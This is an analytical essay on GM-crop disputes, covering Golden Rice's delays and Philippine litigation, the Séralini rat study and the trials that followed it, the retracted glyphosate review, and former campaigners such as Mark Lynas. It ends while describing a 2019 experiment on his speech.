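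In June 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter asking Greenpeace to end its campaign against GM crops, especially Golden Rice. Richard Roberts, who had shared the 1993 prize in medicine, organised the letter. The signatories asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". Wilhelmina Pelegrina of Greenpeace Southeast Asia replied that the rice was "something that doesn't even exist" and that accusations of blocking it were false because it had failed as a solution and was not on sale.

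Greenpeace was right that no finished product was waiting for permission, since no one applied to test GR2E in Philippine fields or sell it as food there until February 2017. But Greenpeace was trying to stop the rice from ever reaching the market. It signed a protest against those applications within weeks and later joined the lawsuit that ended commercial planting. Most of the laureates had no special knowledge of rice breeding or nutrition. Their signatures show that eminent scientists accepted the safety of GM crops, but not that Greenpeace had caused the delay.

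### How many life-years the delay cost

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from "The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition", a 2014 paper by the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman. They calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade because of the delay, counting healthy years lost to blindness as well as years lost to early death.

Wesseler and Zilberman assumed that a government may sensibly wait before making a decision that is hard to reverse. They calculated that the feared costs of approving Golden Rice must have been at least $199 million a year to justify waiting so long, given its large health benefits. They treated this figure as a measure of the opposition's power.

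Wesseler and Zilberman assumed a modest health benefit of about 140,000 life-years a year, while an earlier study by Alexander Stein and colleagues had put India's total loss from vitamin A deficiency at 2.3 million. Their starting date is the weak point, because they treated the rice as available from the early 2000s, when only the first version existed and a child would have had to eat more than a kilogram of it a day. They also inferred the feared costs from the delay itself, so their model cannot separate political opposition from other causes. Years that breeders spent fixing poor yields would count as evidence of the opposition's power.

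The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover studied rice growing in the Philippines, where the most advanced work on Golden Rice was taking place. In "Disembedding grain", published in 2016, they found little support for the claim that activists had delayed the crop. The plants had not done well enough in the breeders' own plots, and the developers had not yet asked for approval to sell them.

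For the years up to 2016, Stone and Glover have the better evidence on the immediate cause of the delay. IRRI itself reported the low yields, and campaigners had no part in where the inserted DNA landed in the rice genome. But breeding and regulation are harder to separate than their account suggests. Breeders of ordinary crops discard thousands of plants before they find a good one, and can change their choice late. Rules that make each genetic insertion expensive to test discourage developers of modified crops from doing the same. Ed Regis, who wrote a history of Golden Rice in 2019, blamed such rules more than Greenpeace's direct actions. Campaigners helped create the political demand for strict rules, so they may bear some indirect responsibility, but nobody has measured how many years of delay this caused.

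The wider literature on Golden Rice is not very independent. *From disagreements to dialogue* examined 64 articles, of which 77 percent were favourable. People connected with the Golden Rice project or employed by Syngenta or Monsanto had written 42 percent of them. These ties do not make the articles wrong, but they make a count of favourable papers poor evidence of how well the rice would work.

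### Philippine approval in 2021

An earlier lawsuit had changed the Philippine rules. Greenpeace and a farmers' network called MASIPAG had gone to court in 2012 to stop trials of a Bt eggplant. In December 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for them, struck down the existing regulations on GM crops and froze new applications until the government replaced them. The government issued new regulations in 2016, which required the safety committee for each field trial to include a local elected official. That July the court set aside its ruling because the eggplant trials had ended long before, but the new regulations remained.

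The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied under these rules in 2017. In 2018, regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States found the rice safe to eat. The US Food and Drug Administration added that it contained too little beta-carotene to justify a nutritional claim on an American label. Critics often quote this statement, but the labelling rule concerns American shoppers, who eat much less rice than people in the Philippines do. The Philippine Bureau of Plant Industry allowed field trials in May 2019, use as food that December, and commercial planting on 21 July 2021.

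Farmers grew the rice on 38 hectares in the wet season of 2022 and on 117 hectares a year later. Average yields fell from 3.9 tonnes per hectare to 3.2, although some farms got more than 8. Zagado and colleagues report that farmers found the rice no more expensive to grow than ordinary varieties. They surveyed 694 people in households at risk of vitamin A deficiency and had traders sell the rice in markets, but they did not measure whether eating it improved anyone's vitamin A levels.

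### The court case

In October 2022 MASIPAG, Greenpeace and 12 other petitioners asked the Philippine Supreme Court for a writ of *kalikasan* ("nature"), a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The court issued the writ in April 2023 and sent the case to the Court of Appeals to hear the evidence. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit for Golden Rice and stopped work on Bt eggplant (Philippine Court of Appeals 2024).

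One of the court's reasons was procedural. When PhilRice applied for the trials in 2017, its safety committee for Isabela province had no member sitting as a local elected official. On 28 May 2019, eight days after receiving the trial permit, the institute asked to add one. An official testified that one of the original members had been an elected village councillor, but the application listed her as president of a rural women's federation, and the court refused to count her. It held that the trial permit was invalid, and that the planting permit was also invalid because it depended on a valid trial.

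The judges also cited conflicting scientific views and said courts must apply the precautionary principle where full certainty is lacking. They banned commercial planting until the government submitted proof of safety and showed that it had met all legal requirements. The government had argued that its environmental experts found no significant risk because rice mostly pollinates itself, the new trait does not kill insects, and farmers would grow Golden Rice in irrigated lowlands, far from most traditional highland varieties.

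The court held that requiring an elected official on the committee was a safeguard, not a formality, because the official gives local people a voice in assessing risk. The official's absence did not make the rice dangerous, and PhilRice could have avoided the problem by following the rule from the start. The demand for proof of safety is harder to satisfy, because four national regulators had already found the rice safe to eat and the court did not consider their conclusions sufficient.

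By the end of April 2024, 50 members of the Philippines' national science academy, NAST PHL, had signed a statement saying that the decision unnecessarily delayed overdue innovations (NAST PHL, 2024). Greenpeace (2024) called the outcome a win for Filipino farmers and accused the crops' supporters of forcing Western products on the country "in a neocolonial fashion". It recommended more varied diets and ecological farming instead. The charge of corporate control applies less to Golden Rice than to most GM crops, because a Philippine government institute developed the local varieties and poor farmers can save the seed.

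The April decision had also frozen all applications for GM crops and imports. BusinessWorld's *Court of Appeals narrows scope of GMO ruling after gov't motion* reported that the court dropped that order on 15 August after the government asked it to reconsider. The court accepted that developers of other crops had not had a chance to be heard. The government had also warned that livestock farmers depended on imported GM maize and soya. The orders against Golden Rice and Bt eggplant stayed in force.

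PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Stone and Glover's conclusion no longer describes the main obstacle in the Philippines, where a lawsuit brought by campaigners has kept an approved variety out of farmers' fields since April 2024.

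Golden Rice also stalled in Bangladesh, without a lawsuit. Scientists there applied for approval in 2017 and were still waiting more than six years later.

### The iron and zinc rice of 2026

In April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice for commercial planting, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). This rice, HIZ039, has more iron and zinc but no added beta-carotene, and is meant to reduce anaemia and stunted growth. PhilRice still had to register a variety and study its nutritional effects. The Philippines could not have approved the rice if the court had kept its freeze on all GM applications.

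MASIPAG asked the government to suspend planting, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026). The group said malnutrition came from poverty, low wages and high prices, and that "techno-fixes" would not solve it. One of its officers warned that corporations would own the seed, although ISAAA's *HIZ039* lists PhilRice as the developer.

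Some reports have confused these crops. ISAAA's *High-Zinc Rice Achieves High Yield in Ilocos Norte Pilot in the Philippines* (July 2026) announced a successful harvest of Golden Rice, but the farmer it described had grown Zinc Rice 2, a different variety that was already registered. His harvest of 8.14 tonnes per hectare therefore doesn't show how well Golden Rice yields or that anyone had resumed planting it.

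### Capsules, fortified food and Golden Rice

Children can get vitamin A in other ways. Health workers in many countries give young children a high-dose capsule every four to six months, at a cost of a dollar or two per child each year. A Cochrane review of trials covering more than a million children found that the capsules reduced deaths by about 12 percent. But health workers have to reach every child repeatedly, and the programmes depend on budgets and donors. Governments can also require companies to add vitamin A to common foods, as the Philippines has done for flour, sugar and cooking oil under a law passed in 2000. This works without anyone changing their diet, but it does less for families who buy little processed food.

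These methods, along with better diets and health care, have coincided with large improvements. Gretchen Stevens and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2015 that vitamin A deficiency among young children in low- and middle-income countries fell from 39 percent in 1991 to 29 percent in 2013. It fell from 42 to 6 percent in East and Southeast Asia, but in 2013 it was still 44 percent in South Asia and 48 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Golden Rice could probably help most in South Asia, where many poor families eat rice at nearly every meal. It would help less in the many parts of Africa where people mainly eat maize or cassava.

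Both sides can cite Philippine figures on vitamin A deficiency. Stone and Glover pointed out that the rate among young children fell from about 40 percent in 2003 to 15 percent in 2008, without Golden Rice. But Zagado and colleagues give a rate of 15.5 percent for 2018 and 2019, or about two million children under five, so progress had stopped even though the capsules and fortified foods continued. They propose adding the rice to these programmes. Its advantage is that families who grow it get some vitamin A from every harvest. Nobody has yet tested whether eating it for months reduces deficiency in a whole community, and the court's order has stopped the planting that could supply rice for such a trial.

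## The Séralini rat study and the trials that followed it, 2012 to 2025

Companies' rat trials of GM crops usually lasted 90 days, while people might eat the crops all their lives. Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France, argued that such trials were too short to reveal slow damage. In September 2012 he and seven colleagues reported that rats fed GM maize or the weedkiller Roundup for two years had more tumours and died sooner than rats fed neither. The study caused the biggest dispute over a feeding experiment since Arpad Pusztai's work on GM potatoes.

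### The experiment

The maize was NK603, a Monsanto variety that survives glyphosate and that the EU had approved for food and animal feed. Séralini's team divided 200 Sprague-Dawley rats, a common laboratory strain, into ten groups of ten males and ten females. The control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three groups ate GM maize as 11, 22 or 33 percent of their diet, and three ate the same amounts of GM maize from fields sprayed with Roundup. The last three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing Roundup, at concentrations from 0.1 parts per billion to 0.5 percent.

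The abstract of the original paper, *Long term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide* (2012), stated that treated females died "2-3 times more than controls". *Republished study* (Séralini, Clair and colleagues, 2014) gives the full figures. Two of the ten control females died before the control group's average lifespan, compared with up to seven in some groups fed GM maize. Five control females had mammary tumours, compared with six to ten in each treated group. Male death rates were higher in only three of the nine treated groups. The team also reported more liver and kidney disease, and suggested that Roundup and the GM maize both disturbed the rats' hormones.

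### The press launch and its political effect

The study cost €3.2 million. Séralini ran it with CRIIGEN, a French group critical of GM food whose scientific board he headed. A book by Séralini, a film and a television documentary came out at about the same time as the paper.

Journalists who received the paper before publication had to sign an agreement not to discuss it with other scientists, according to Scientific American's *Hyped Genetically Modified Maize Study Faces Growing Scrutiny*, reprinted from *Nature*. Anyone who broke the agreement could be billed for the cost of the study. Journalists therefore couldn't ask outside experts about the paper, as they normally would, and many of the first stories showed rats with huge tumours but included no independent criticism. The paper's photographs of whole rats showed only treated animals, although half of the control females also had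 mammary tumours. The ethics committee of France's national research centre, the CNRS, called the publicity inappropriate for an objective scientific debate.

Politicians reacted within days. *Rat Study Sparks Furor over Genetically Modified Foods*, by Butler, reported that the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, said his government would press for a Europe-wide ban on the maize if the results were confirmed. Russia temporarily banned imports of the maize, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Smell a rat?* (2012). In California, supporters of Proposition 37, the labelling measure, cited the study in the weeks before the vote.

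Six French national academies jointly dismissed Séralini's study as a "non-event", and EFSA and several national agencies rejected its conclusions. Séralini refused to give EFSA his data until the agency published the evidence behind its own approval of NK603. CRIIGEN responded with a list of almost 200 scientists from more than 30 countries who backed the study, according to EUbusiness' *EU rejects French report linking GM corn to cancer*.

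### What ten rats can show

Sprague-Dawley rats often develop tumours without any treatment. Researchers have found them in more than 70 percent of untreated females over a lifetime. If each female has a 70 percent chance of a tumour, the chance that all ten in a group get one is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The chance that exactly nine do is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 12 percent. In a group of ten females on a harmless diet, nine or more would therefore develop tumours about 15 percent of the time.

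Séralini had nine treated groups of female rats. Even if neither the maize nor the Roundup had any effect, each group would have a 15 percent chance of reaching nine cases. The chance that at least one group would do so is 1 − 0.85⁹, or about 77 percent, so a single alarming group is to be expected.

Chance can also make the control group look unusually healthy. At the same 70 percent rate, a group of ten has five or fewer cases about 15 percent of the time. Séralini compared all nine treated groups with the same ten control females, so a low count among them would have made every treated group look ill.

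This calculation depends on the assumed rate, and the 70 percent figure is for tumours of any kind. Séralini and his colleagues maintained that their treated females had about three times as many mammary tumours as the females in the largest earlier study of the strain. If the true rate was 50 percent, as in their control group, the chance of nine or more cases falls to about 1 percent for a single group and about 9 percent for at least one of nine groups. Four of the treated groups had nine or ten females with mammary tumours.

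Combining the treated groups gives a fairer test. Of their 90 females, 72 had mammary tumours, compared with five of the ten controls. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference this large would occur by chance just under 5 percent of the time. That would barely pass the usual threshold if it were the only comparison, but the team examined 34 organs and 56 blood, urine and other measurements. For the largest difference in female deaths, seven against two, the same test gives about 7 percent, before allowing for the number of groups. These results could justify a larger trial, but they are weak evidence of harm.

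The comparison between doses weakens the case further. Females that drank the weakest Roundup solution had 20 mammary tumours between them, while those that drank the strongest, which was about 50 million times as concentrated, had 12. Séralini's team replied that chemicals that disrupt hormones do not always do more harm at higher doses. That is true of some chemicals, but chance can also produce an irregular pattern in small groups.

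### Séralini's defence

For two-year trials, the OECD recommends at least 20 rats of each sex per group to study toxicity and at least 50 to study cancer. It recommends 65 or more if fewer than half the rats are likely to survive, as with this strain. Séralini answered that he had planned a toxicity study and had not expected tumours, and that OECD rules require blood tests on only ten rats per group. But he had promoted the tumours as his main finding. EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* noted that his team had acknowledged that the study was limited as a basis for conclusions about cancer and deaths, which contradicted the paper's claims about both.

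Séralini's best argument was that if ten rats per group are too few to demonstrate harm, they are also too few to demonstrate safety. Monsanto had used the same strain and 20 rats per group in its own 90-day trial of NK603, but had tested the blood of only ten per group.

This is partly right, but the two trials measured different things. Blood chemistry varies little among young rats, so researchers can detect a moderate change in 90 days with a modest group. A tumour is either present or absent, and old rats often have one anyway, so researchers need many more animals to detect a difference. The 90-day trial was also only one part of the safety assessment.

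### Retraction and republication

On 19 November 2013 A. Wallace Hayes, the editor of *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, asked Séralini to withdraw the paper. According to the letter in Retraction Watch's *Controversial Seralini GMO-rats paper to be retracted* (2013), a panel had examined the raw data and had many concerns about their quality. Séralini refused, and the publisher announced the retraction on 28 November in *Elsevier Announces Article Retraction from Journal Food and Chemical Toxicology* (2013). Hayes found no fraud or intentional misrepresentation, but retracted the paper because the small groups and the choice of rat strain made the results inconclusive.

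Séralini, Mesnage and colleagues attacked the retraction in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* (2014). They pointed out that the journal had known the strain and number of rats when it accepted the paper. In early 2013 the journal had also appointed Richard Goodman as an editor. He had worked for Monsanto for seven years and had written to the journal to complain about the study. Until Séralini's team objected, Goodman belonged to the subcommittee that requested the raw data. According to an open letter in Times Higher Education, the rules of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, did not allow a retraction on such grounds.

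The objection is reasonable, because journals publish many inconclusive studies and rarely retract them for that reason, and appointing a former Monsanto employee in the middle of the dispute made the process look partial. But these problems with the retraction don't make the study's results any stronger. In June 2014 *Environmental Sciences Europe* republished the paper, and Séralini's team released data with it. The reviewers checked only that the scientific content had not changed, and the editor added a note that republication did not imply any judgement of that content.

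### Three publicly funded trials

Three publicly funded projects tested GM maize on rats. GRACE, funded by the EU, ran 90-day and one-year trials with the Bt maize MON 810. GMO90+, a French project, fed rats MON 810 or NK603 for six months. Neither of these two found harmful effects from the maize.

The third project, G-TwYST, came closest to repeating Séralini's experiment. The EU paid for it partly to address his concerns, according to G-TwYST's *Final Report Summary*. Its researchers ran two 90-day trials and one two-year trial of NK603, and published the results in 2019. They invited more than 700 people from industry, campaign groups, government and research to comment on their plans and draft results, and answered the 158 written comments they received. They also made the raw data public.

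Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019) report the two-year trial in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. They used Wistar Han rats, a strain with fewer spontaneous tumours. In each group, they studied 50 rats of each sex for cancer and killed another 20 of each sex after one year to look for earlier damage. The control group's diet contained 33 percent ordinary maize. The other four groups' diets contained 11 or 33 percent GM maize, either sprayed with Roundup in the field or unsprayed. The staff looking after the rats did not know which diet each animal received, but the pathologist examining the tissue did. Steinberg and colleagues defended this as standard practice because it helps a pathologist notice subtle changes.

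The trial did not reproduce Séralini's main finding. The researchers recorded 22 mammary tumours in the control females, 25 in those that ate the largest amount of unsprayed GM maize and 19 in those that ate the largest amount of sprayed GM maize. With 50 rats per group, they would almost certainly have noticed an increase as large as the one in Séralini's study. They also found similar levels of caffeic acid, a plant compound, in the GM and control diets. Séralini had found less of it in his GM maize and suggested that this might explain the tumours.

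### The extra deaths among male rats

One result was awkward. Of the 50 males on the highest dose of sprayed GM maize, 27 died or had to be killed before the end of the trial, compared with 18 of the 50 control males. The numbers of early deaths in each group of 50 were:

| | Control | 11% GM maize | 33% GM maize | 11% GM maize, sprayed | 33% GM maize, sprayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Males | 18 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
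| Females | 24 | 26 | 20 | 19 | 17 |

The difference between 27 and 18 had a p-value of 0.03 in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase in deaths. Steinberg and colleagues attributed the extra deaths mainly to pituitary tumours, which killed 17 males in the high-dose group and 12 controls. But these tumours were no more common overall in the high-dose group, where 58 percent of males had them, compared with 62 percent of controls. The high-dose males had also become heavier in the second year, and earlier studies had shown that heavy rats with unlimited food get tumours sooner and die younger. The researchers concluded that the weight gain explained the deaths and that the GM maize was not specifically to blame.

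This explanation leaves out why those males gained more weight. The project's summary attributes the gain to increased feed consumption, but it also reports that the surviving males ate about as much as the controls. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the diet had caused the weight gain.

Chance is a better explanation. The trial made eight comparisons, four GM diets against the control diet in each sex. If they were independent, there would be about a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁸) that at least one would reach the 3 percent level by luck. Goedhart and van der Voet (2018), in *G-TwYST Study A*, counted 48 tests of survival and deaths, some of which tested the same data in different ways. Three gave a probability below 5 percent, about as many as chance would produce. One of these suggested that males fed sprayed GM maize died at 1.73 times the rate of males fed unsprayed GM maize.

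The rest of the table also counts against a real effect. Males on the lower dose of sprayed maize died as often as controls, and females on the high dose died less often. With the sexes combined, 44 of the 100 rats on the high dose died early, compared with 42 of the 100 controls. If the male deaths were proof of danger, the female figures would, by the same reasoning, be a sign of protection. An effect specific to males remains possible, but these figures alone are poor evidence for it.

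### Séralini's objections and the limits of the trial

Séralini and his colleagues argued in 2014 that laboratory feed often contains pesticides and GM crops. If these cause tumours, control rats will develop them too, and researchers will mistake the resulting tumour rate for the strain's natural one. This objection also applies to G-TwYST, in which every diet, including the control diet, contained about 30 to 140 micrograms of glyphosate per kilogram. That is at least 600 times the concentration in the weakest solution Séralini had called harmful, so on his theory the controls had been exposed too.

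The objection is much stronger for Roundup than for the maize. The control diet contained only traces of GM material, while the high-dose diets were one-third GM maize, so the trial could still compare them. The sprayed maize contained no more than 16 micrograms of glyphosate per kilogram, less than the finished diets contained, so residues on it are unlikely to have caused the extra male deaths.

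At the project's final conference, some participants said that the researchers should have used much more herbicide on the maize. The researchers answered that farmers would not use that much. The trial is good evidence about eating NK603, but it did not test Roundup in drinking water, which Séralini had given to the groups that developed the most tumours.

Even a trial with 50 rats per group can miss a small effect. If 10 percent of control rats have a certain disease, a trial of this size can reliably detect only an increase to about 32 percent or more. Doubling the number of rats would lower that threshold only to 24 percent. Steinberg and colleagues, who used 1,160 rats in the three trials, concluded that whole-food rat trials add little to other safety tests when they aren't designed to look for a specific danger. They also found no scientific basis for the 90-day trial that the EU made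 compulsory in 2013 for new GM plants.

### The glyphosate review that Monsanto ghostwrote

Séralini had complained that companies controlled much of the evidence on their own products, and one paper on the weedkiller glyphosate supports that complaint. In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. Regulators and scientists treated it as an independent summary for years. In 2017, documents from lawsuits against Monsanto showed that the company's employees had written much of the review without being named as authors.

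Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes later studied how people had used the review and found that most citations carried no warning even after 2017, according to Nestle (2025), a nutrition scholar who writes about the food industry. Kaurov asked the journal to retract the review, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, and the journal did so in late 2025. The retraction notice, which Nestle (2026) quotes, said that the review's conclusions about cancer rested only on unpublished Monsanto studies and that its authors had left out other long-term studies. It also raised possible conflicts of interest. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse the retraction.

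The retraction removes a prominent argument for glyphosate's safety but does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. The US Environmental Protection Agency said it had considered more than 6,000 studies and that its next assessment would not rely on the review, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The retraction also has little bearing on GM food, because the review was about a weedkiller and many GM crops, such as MON 810 maize, are not engineered to tolerate it.

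Monsanto's part in writing the glyphosate review gives people a good reason to distrust the company's account of its own products, and to ask who really wrote a reassuring paper. Séralini's paper was retracted after 14 months, although the editor found no fraud, while the glyphosate review was retracted only eight years after court documents had exposed Monsanto's role.

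## Campaigners who changed their minds in public, 2010 onwards

Mark Lynas, who blamed Western environmentalists for deaths in Zambia, had himself campaigned against GM crops, joining activists who pulled them up in Britain in the late 1990s. On 3 January 2013 he apologised for this at the Oxford Farming Conference, in a speech that made news around the world. Supporters of GM crops have cited him ever since as an example of an environmentalist who changed sides after looking at the evidence. His critics say that he was never important in the campaign and that the biotechnology industry used him.

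### What changed Lynas's mind

Lynas first objected to GM soya because a large American company was putting something new into food without telling people, and because mixing genes between species seemed unnatural. In his speech *Mark Lynas on the benefits of GM* (2013), he attributes his change of mind to his work on global warming. He had studied politics and history, and had to learn to read scientific papers to write two books on the climate. He found himself lecturing people who denied climate change about peer review and scientific consensus.

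In 2008 Lynas was still attacking GM crops in the *Guardian*, although he doubted he had ever read a peer-reviewed paper on plant science. A reader asked in the comments whether he also opposed the wheel because car companies marketed it. He began to read about the subject and decided that most of his beliefs about GM crops were myths. In his book *Seeds of Science* (2018) he wrote that he "couldn't deny the scientific consensus on GMOs" while insisting on the one about climate change and still call himself a science writer. A review excerpted in C C's forum post *Are you anti-GMO?* includes the sentence.

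This is a good argument about food safety, because someone who trusts the national academies on climate change needs a reason to distrust them on GM food. It doesn't apply to objections to patents or weedkillers, on which the academies' findings are mixed. Lynas also overstated it in a 2013 radio interview, KBIA's *Former anti-GMO activist says science changed his mind*, when he said the consensus on GM safety was in many ways stronger than the one on climate change. In the Pew survey two years later, scientists agreed about equally on both.

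### Errors in the 2013 speech

Lynas was right that Bt crops had reduced insecticide spraying and that many farmers wanted GM seed. Some in India and Brazil had planted it before it was legal. But he also said GM crops were safer than crops bred by mutagenesis, a stronger claim than the main expert reviews make.

Another of his "myths" concerned Terminator technology, which would have made a crop's seeds sterile so that farmers had to buy new ones. Lynas said it had never happened, but that was partly because of the campaign against it. Companies had been developing the technology, and after long opposition from campaigners, Monsanto promised in 1999 not to sell it.

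He also praised the aphid-resistant wheat at Rothamsted, saying it would need no pesticides against aphids, but the field trials later found no effect on the insects. He praised the Golden Rice study on Chinese children too and condemned Greenpeace for publicising it, but Tufts University later confirmed serious breaches of research ethics in the study.

Doug Gurian-Sherman, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote in *Science, Dogma, and Mark Lynas* (2013) that the charge that critics were anti-science was a straw man that ignored complex scientific concerns. Tom Macmillan of the Soil Association replied that the British government's farm-scale experiment had found GM crops worse for wildlife overall, according to Farming News' *GM debate flares up in Oxford*. The experiment did find this for beet and spring rape, but not for maize.

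### What Lynas later conceded

Lynas was even harsher a few months later. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Mark Lynas* (2013), he told an audience at Cornell University that opposition to GM crops was essentially a conspiracy theory and had caused many unnecessary deaths.

In January 2018 Lynas returned to Oxford and proposed a "peace treaty". He still held that the argument about safety was over and that governments should drop their bans (Lynas 2018). But he now put much of the blame for the dispute on Monsanto, for introducing the technology to sell more weedkiller. He guessed that environmentalists would have reacted differently to a crop launched mainly to reduce pesticide use, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. He called the environmental gains so far "marginal, trivial even". Weeds had become resistant to Roundup, as Greenpeace and the Soil Association had warned,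 and companies were responding with crops that tolerated another weedkiller. He wanted full labelling, including for gene-edited food, even if it raised prices.

In 2013 he called the campaign "explicitly an anti-science movement", but in 2018 he asked people to stop using the term "anti-science" because the activists opposed one particular innovation, not the scientific method. He also criticised the Nobel laureates for accusing Greenpeace of a crime against humanity.

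Lynas quoted Dennis Gonsalves, who developed a virus-resistant GM papaya in Hawaii. Gonsalves respected the belief that moving genes between species was wrong, but said that science could settle whether it was dangerous. Lynas proposed that people argue openly about the ethics, and that anyone who rejected a GM crop should also accept the consequences, such as losing papayas to disease. His book includes a chapter called "What the Anti-GMO Activists Got Right", according to a review in the Daily Herald.

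### Whether Lynas had led the movement

In Oxford, Lynas apologised for having "helped to start the anti-GM movement" in the mid-1990s. A month earlier, he had told an audience in Norwich that he was one of its founders. *Persecuting Biotechnology*, a blog post from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further and credits him with "masterminding" the campaign.

Nineteen people who had worked in environmental groups or GM campaigns denied this in GMWatch's *Background Briefing* (2013). They included Lord Melchett, who led the Greenpeace action at Lyng, and Tony Juniper, a former director of Friends of the Earth. In *The Repentant Environmentalist* (2013), Jonathan Matthews, the founder of GMWatch, pointed out that American scientists and academics had organised against genetic engineering by the early 1980s, and that Greenpeace UK's science director had worked on the subject since 1990. None of the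 leading figures he spoke to remembered Lynas from the protests of 1995 and 1996, though he accepted that Lynas later attended meetings and pulled up crops.

These critics had an obvious motive to play down a defector. Lynas had also written articles for the movement, and the food writer Raj Patel admitted in *Last words on l'affaire Lynas* (2013) that he had cited one of them. But Lynas's later accounts support the critics. In a 2015 article in The New York Times he said only that he had taken part in vandalising field trials. In 2018 he complained that people had accused him of founding the movement, and said that Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer who campaigned against genetic engineering in the 1970s, perhaps had the best claim to be its founder. Lynas was a committed activist but not a founder or a leader. His conversion is therefore much weaker evidence that the movement's leaders had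 lost faith in their case, though this has no bearing on whether he is right about GM food.

### The industry's interest in Lynas

In October 2011 Vidal and Gersmann (2011) reported in the *Guardian* on leaked documents from a public relations company working for EuropaBio, a lobby group whose members included Monsanto and Bayer. EuropaBio wanted well-known "ambassadors" to lobby European leaders, and the documents listed Lynas as a possible one. EuropaBio did not plan to pay the ambassadors directly. According to Matthews, it would help them get press coverage and speaking invitations, but everyone named in the documents denied having been recruited.

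The dates are evidence against the accusation that the industry bought Lynas's conversion. He announced his new view in the *New Statesman* in January 2010, almost two years before the leak, and repeated it on television and in a book. The Martlet, a Canadian student newspaper, called the accusation unsupported.

The industry did use the speech. The campaign that had just defeated GM labelling in California promoted it in an email to the author of an article reproduced in GMWatch's *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal*. Lynas later worked with the Cornell Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology and began in 2014 with a $5.6 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The foundation also funds GM crop development, so the alliance is not a neutral source. That is a reason to check what Lynas has said since, but the alliance came too late to explain why he changed his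 mind in 2010.

African campaigners objected more to Lynas's later work than to his past. In 2018 a network of 50 African groups called him "patronizing" and accused him of misrepresentation, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Mark Lynas*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group, and much of its early money came from the Organic Consumers Association.

### Stephen Tindale and other converts

Stephen Tindale ran Greenpeace UK from 2001 to 2005. In June 2015 he told the BBC's *Panorama* that opposing GM crops was "morally unacceptable" and that people like him "who've opposed it" should say that things had changed, according to The Independent's *Ex-Greenpeace director denounces 'immoral' groups that campaign against GM foods*.

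Four months earlier he had given a different account on his own website, in Climate Answers' *My position on GMOs* (2015). He wrote that he had always wanted governments to judge each GM crop separately. At Greenpeace he was not supposed to depart from the international organisation's position, so he kept GM campaigning to a minimum and authorised no direct action against the crops. He called his change of mind on nuclear power a complete U-turn, but did not say the same about GM crops. If this account is accurate, Tindale led an organisation whose policy he already doubted and waited about ten years to say so, rather than changing his mind.

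His position was also more moderate than the headlines suggested. In *Genetically modified crops* (2015), he called Golden Rice a good use of the technology and Terminator seeds a bad one. He wrote that nobody had proved GM crops safe, because science never settles anything for good, but that the evidence was strong enough to allow the ones that offered enough benefit.

Greenpeace's chief scientist, Doug Parr, replied that if the cautious side was wrong, large companies would wait a few more years for some of their profits, whereas a mistake by the other side could change the environment for ever. His argument leaves out the farmers and consumers who would also lose from the delay, and it applies particularly poorly to Golden Rice, a humanitarian project.

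Supporters of GM crops often add Patrick Moore, an early member of Greenpeace, to the list of converts. University of Pittsburgh lecture notes describe him as its president when it began to campaign against GM crops. But Moore left Greenpeace in 1986, ten years before GM soya reached Europe, so he can't have led that campaign. The same notes mention a former head of Ghana's peasant farmers' association who changed his mind, but they also wrongly describe Lynas as the leader of the British crop destruction. Bill Nye, an American science broadcaster who had voiced doubts about GM crops but never led a campaign against them, announced in 2015 that he had dropped those doubts after visiting Monsanto.

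Some people, mostly scientists, have moved the other way and turned against GM crops. Arpad Pusztai expected his snowdrop potatoes to be harmless and became a critic after his own experiment. Thierry Vrain, a retired Canadian government scientist who had worked in biotechnology, began to speak against GM crops in about 2012. Caius Rommens led the development of a GM potato for the American company Simplot, then renounced it in *Pandora's Potatoes* (2018), arguing that the modification could hide bruised tissue containing toxins. Regulators had found the potatoes as safe as ordinary ones. Anyone who counts Lynas's conversion as evidence for GM crops would have to count Rommens's as evidence against them, so the reasons each man gave have to be checked on their merits.

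### An experiment with Lynas's speech

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues tested whether a conversion story persuades people in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (2019). In the spring of 2017 they showed 727 American adults one of three clips from the Oxford speech:

- In the first, which lasted 90 seconds, Lynas listed four advantages of GM crops.
- In the second, which was about as long, he set each advantage against what he used to believe.
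- The third lasted over three minutes and added how his work on climate change had made him think again.

The viewers answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would eat it and whether they wanted it banned, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. Viewers then rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

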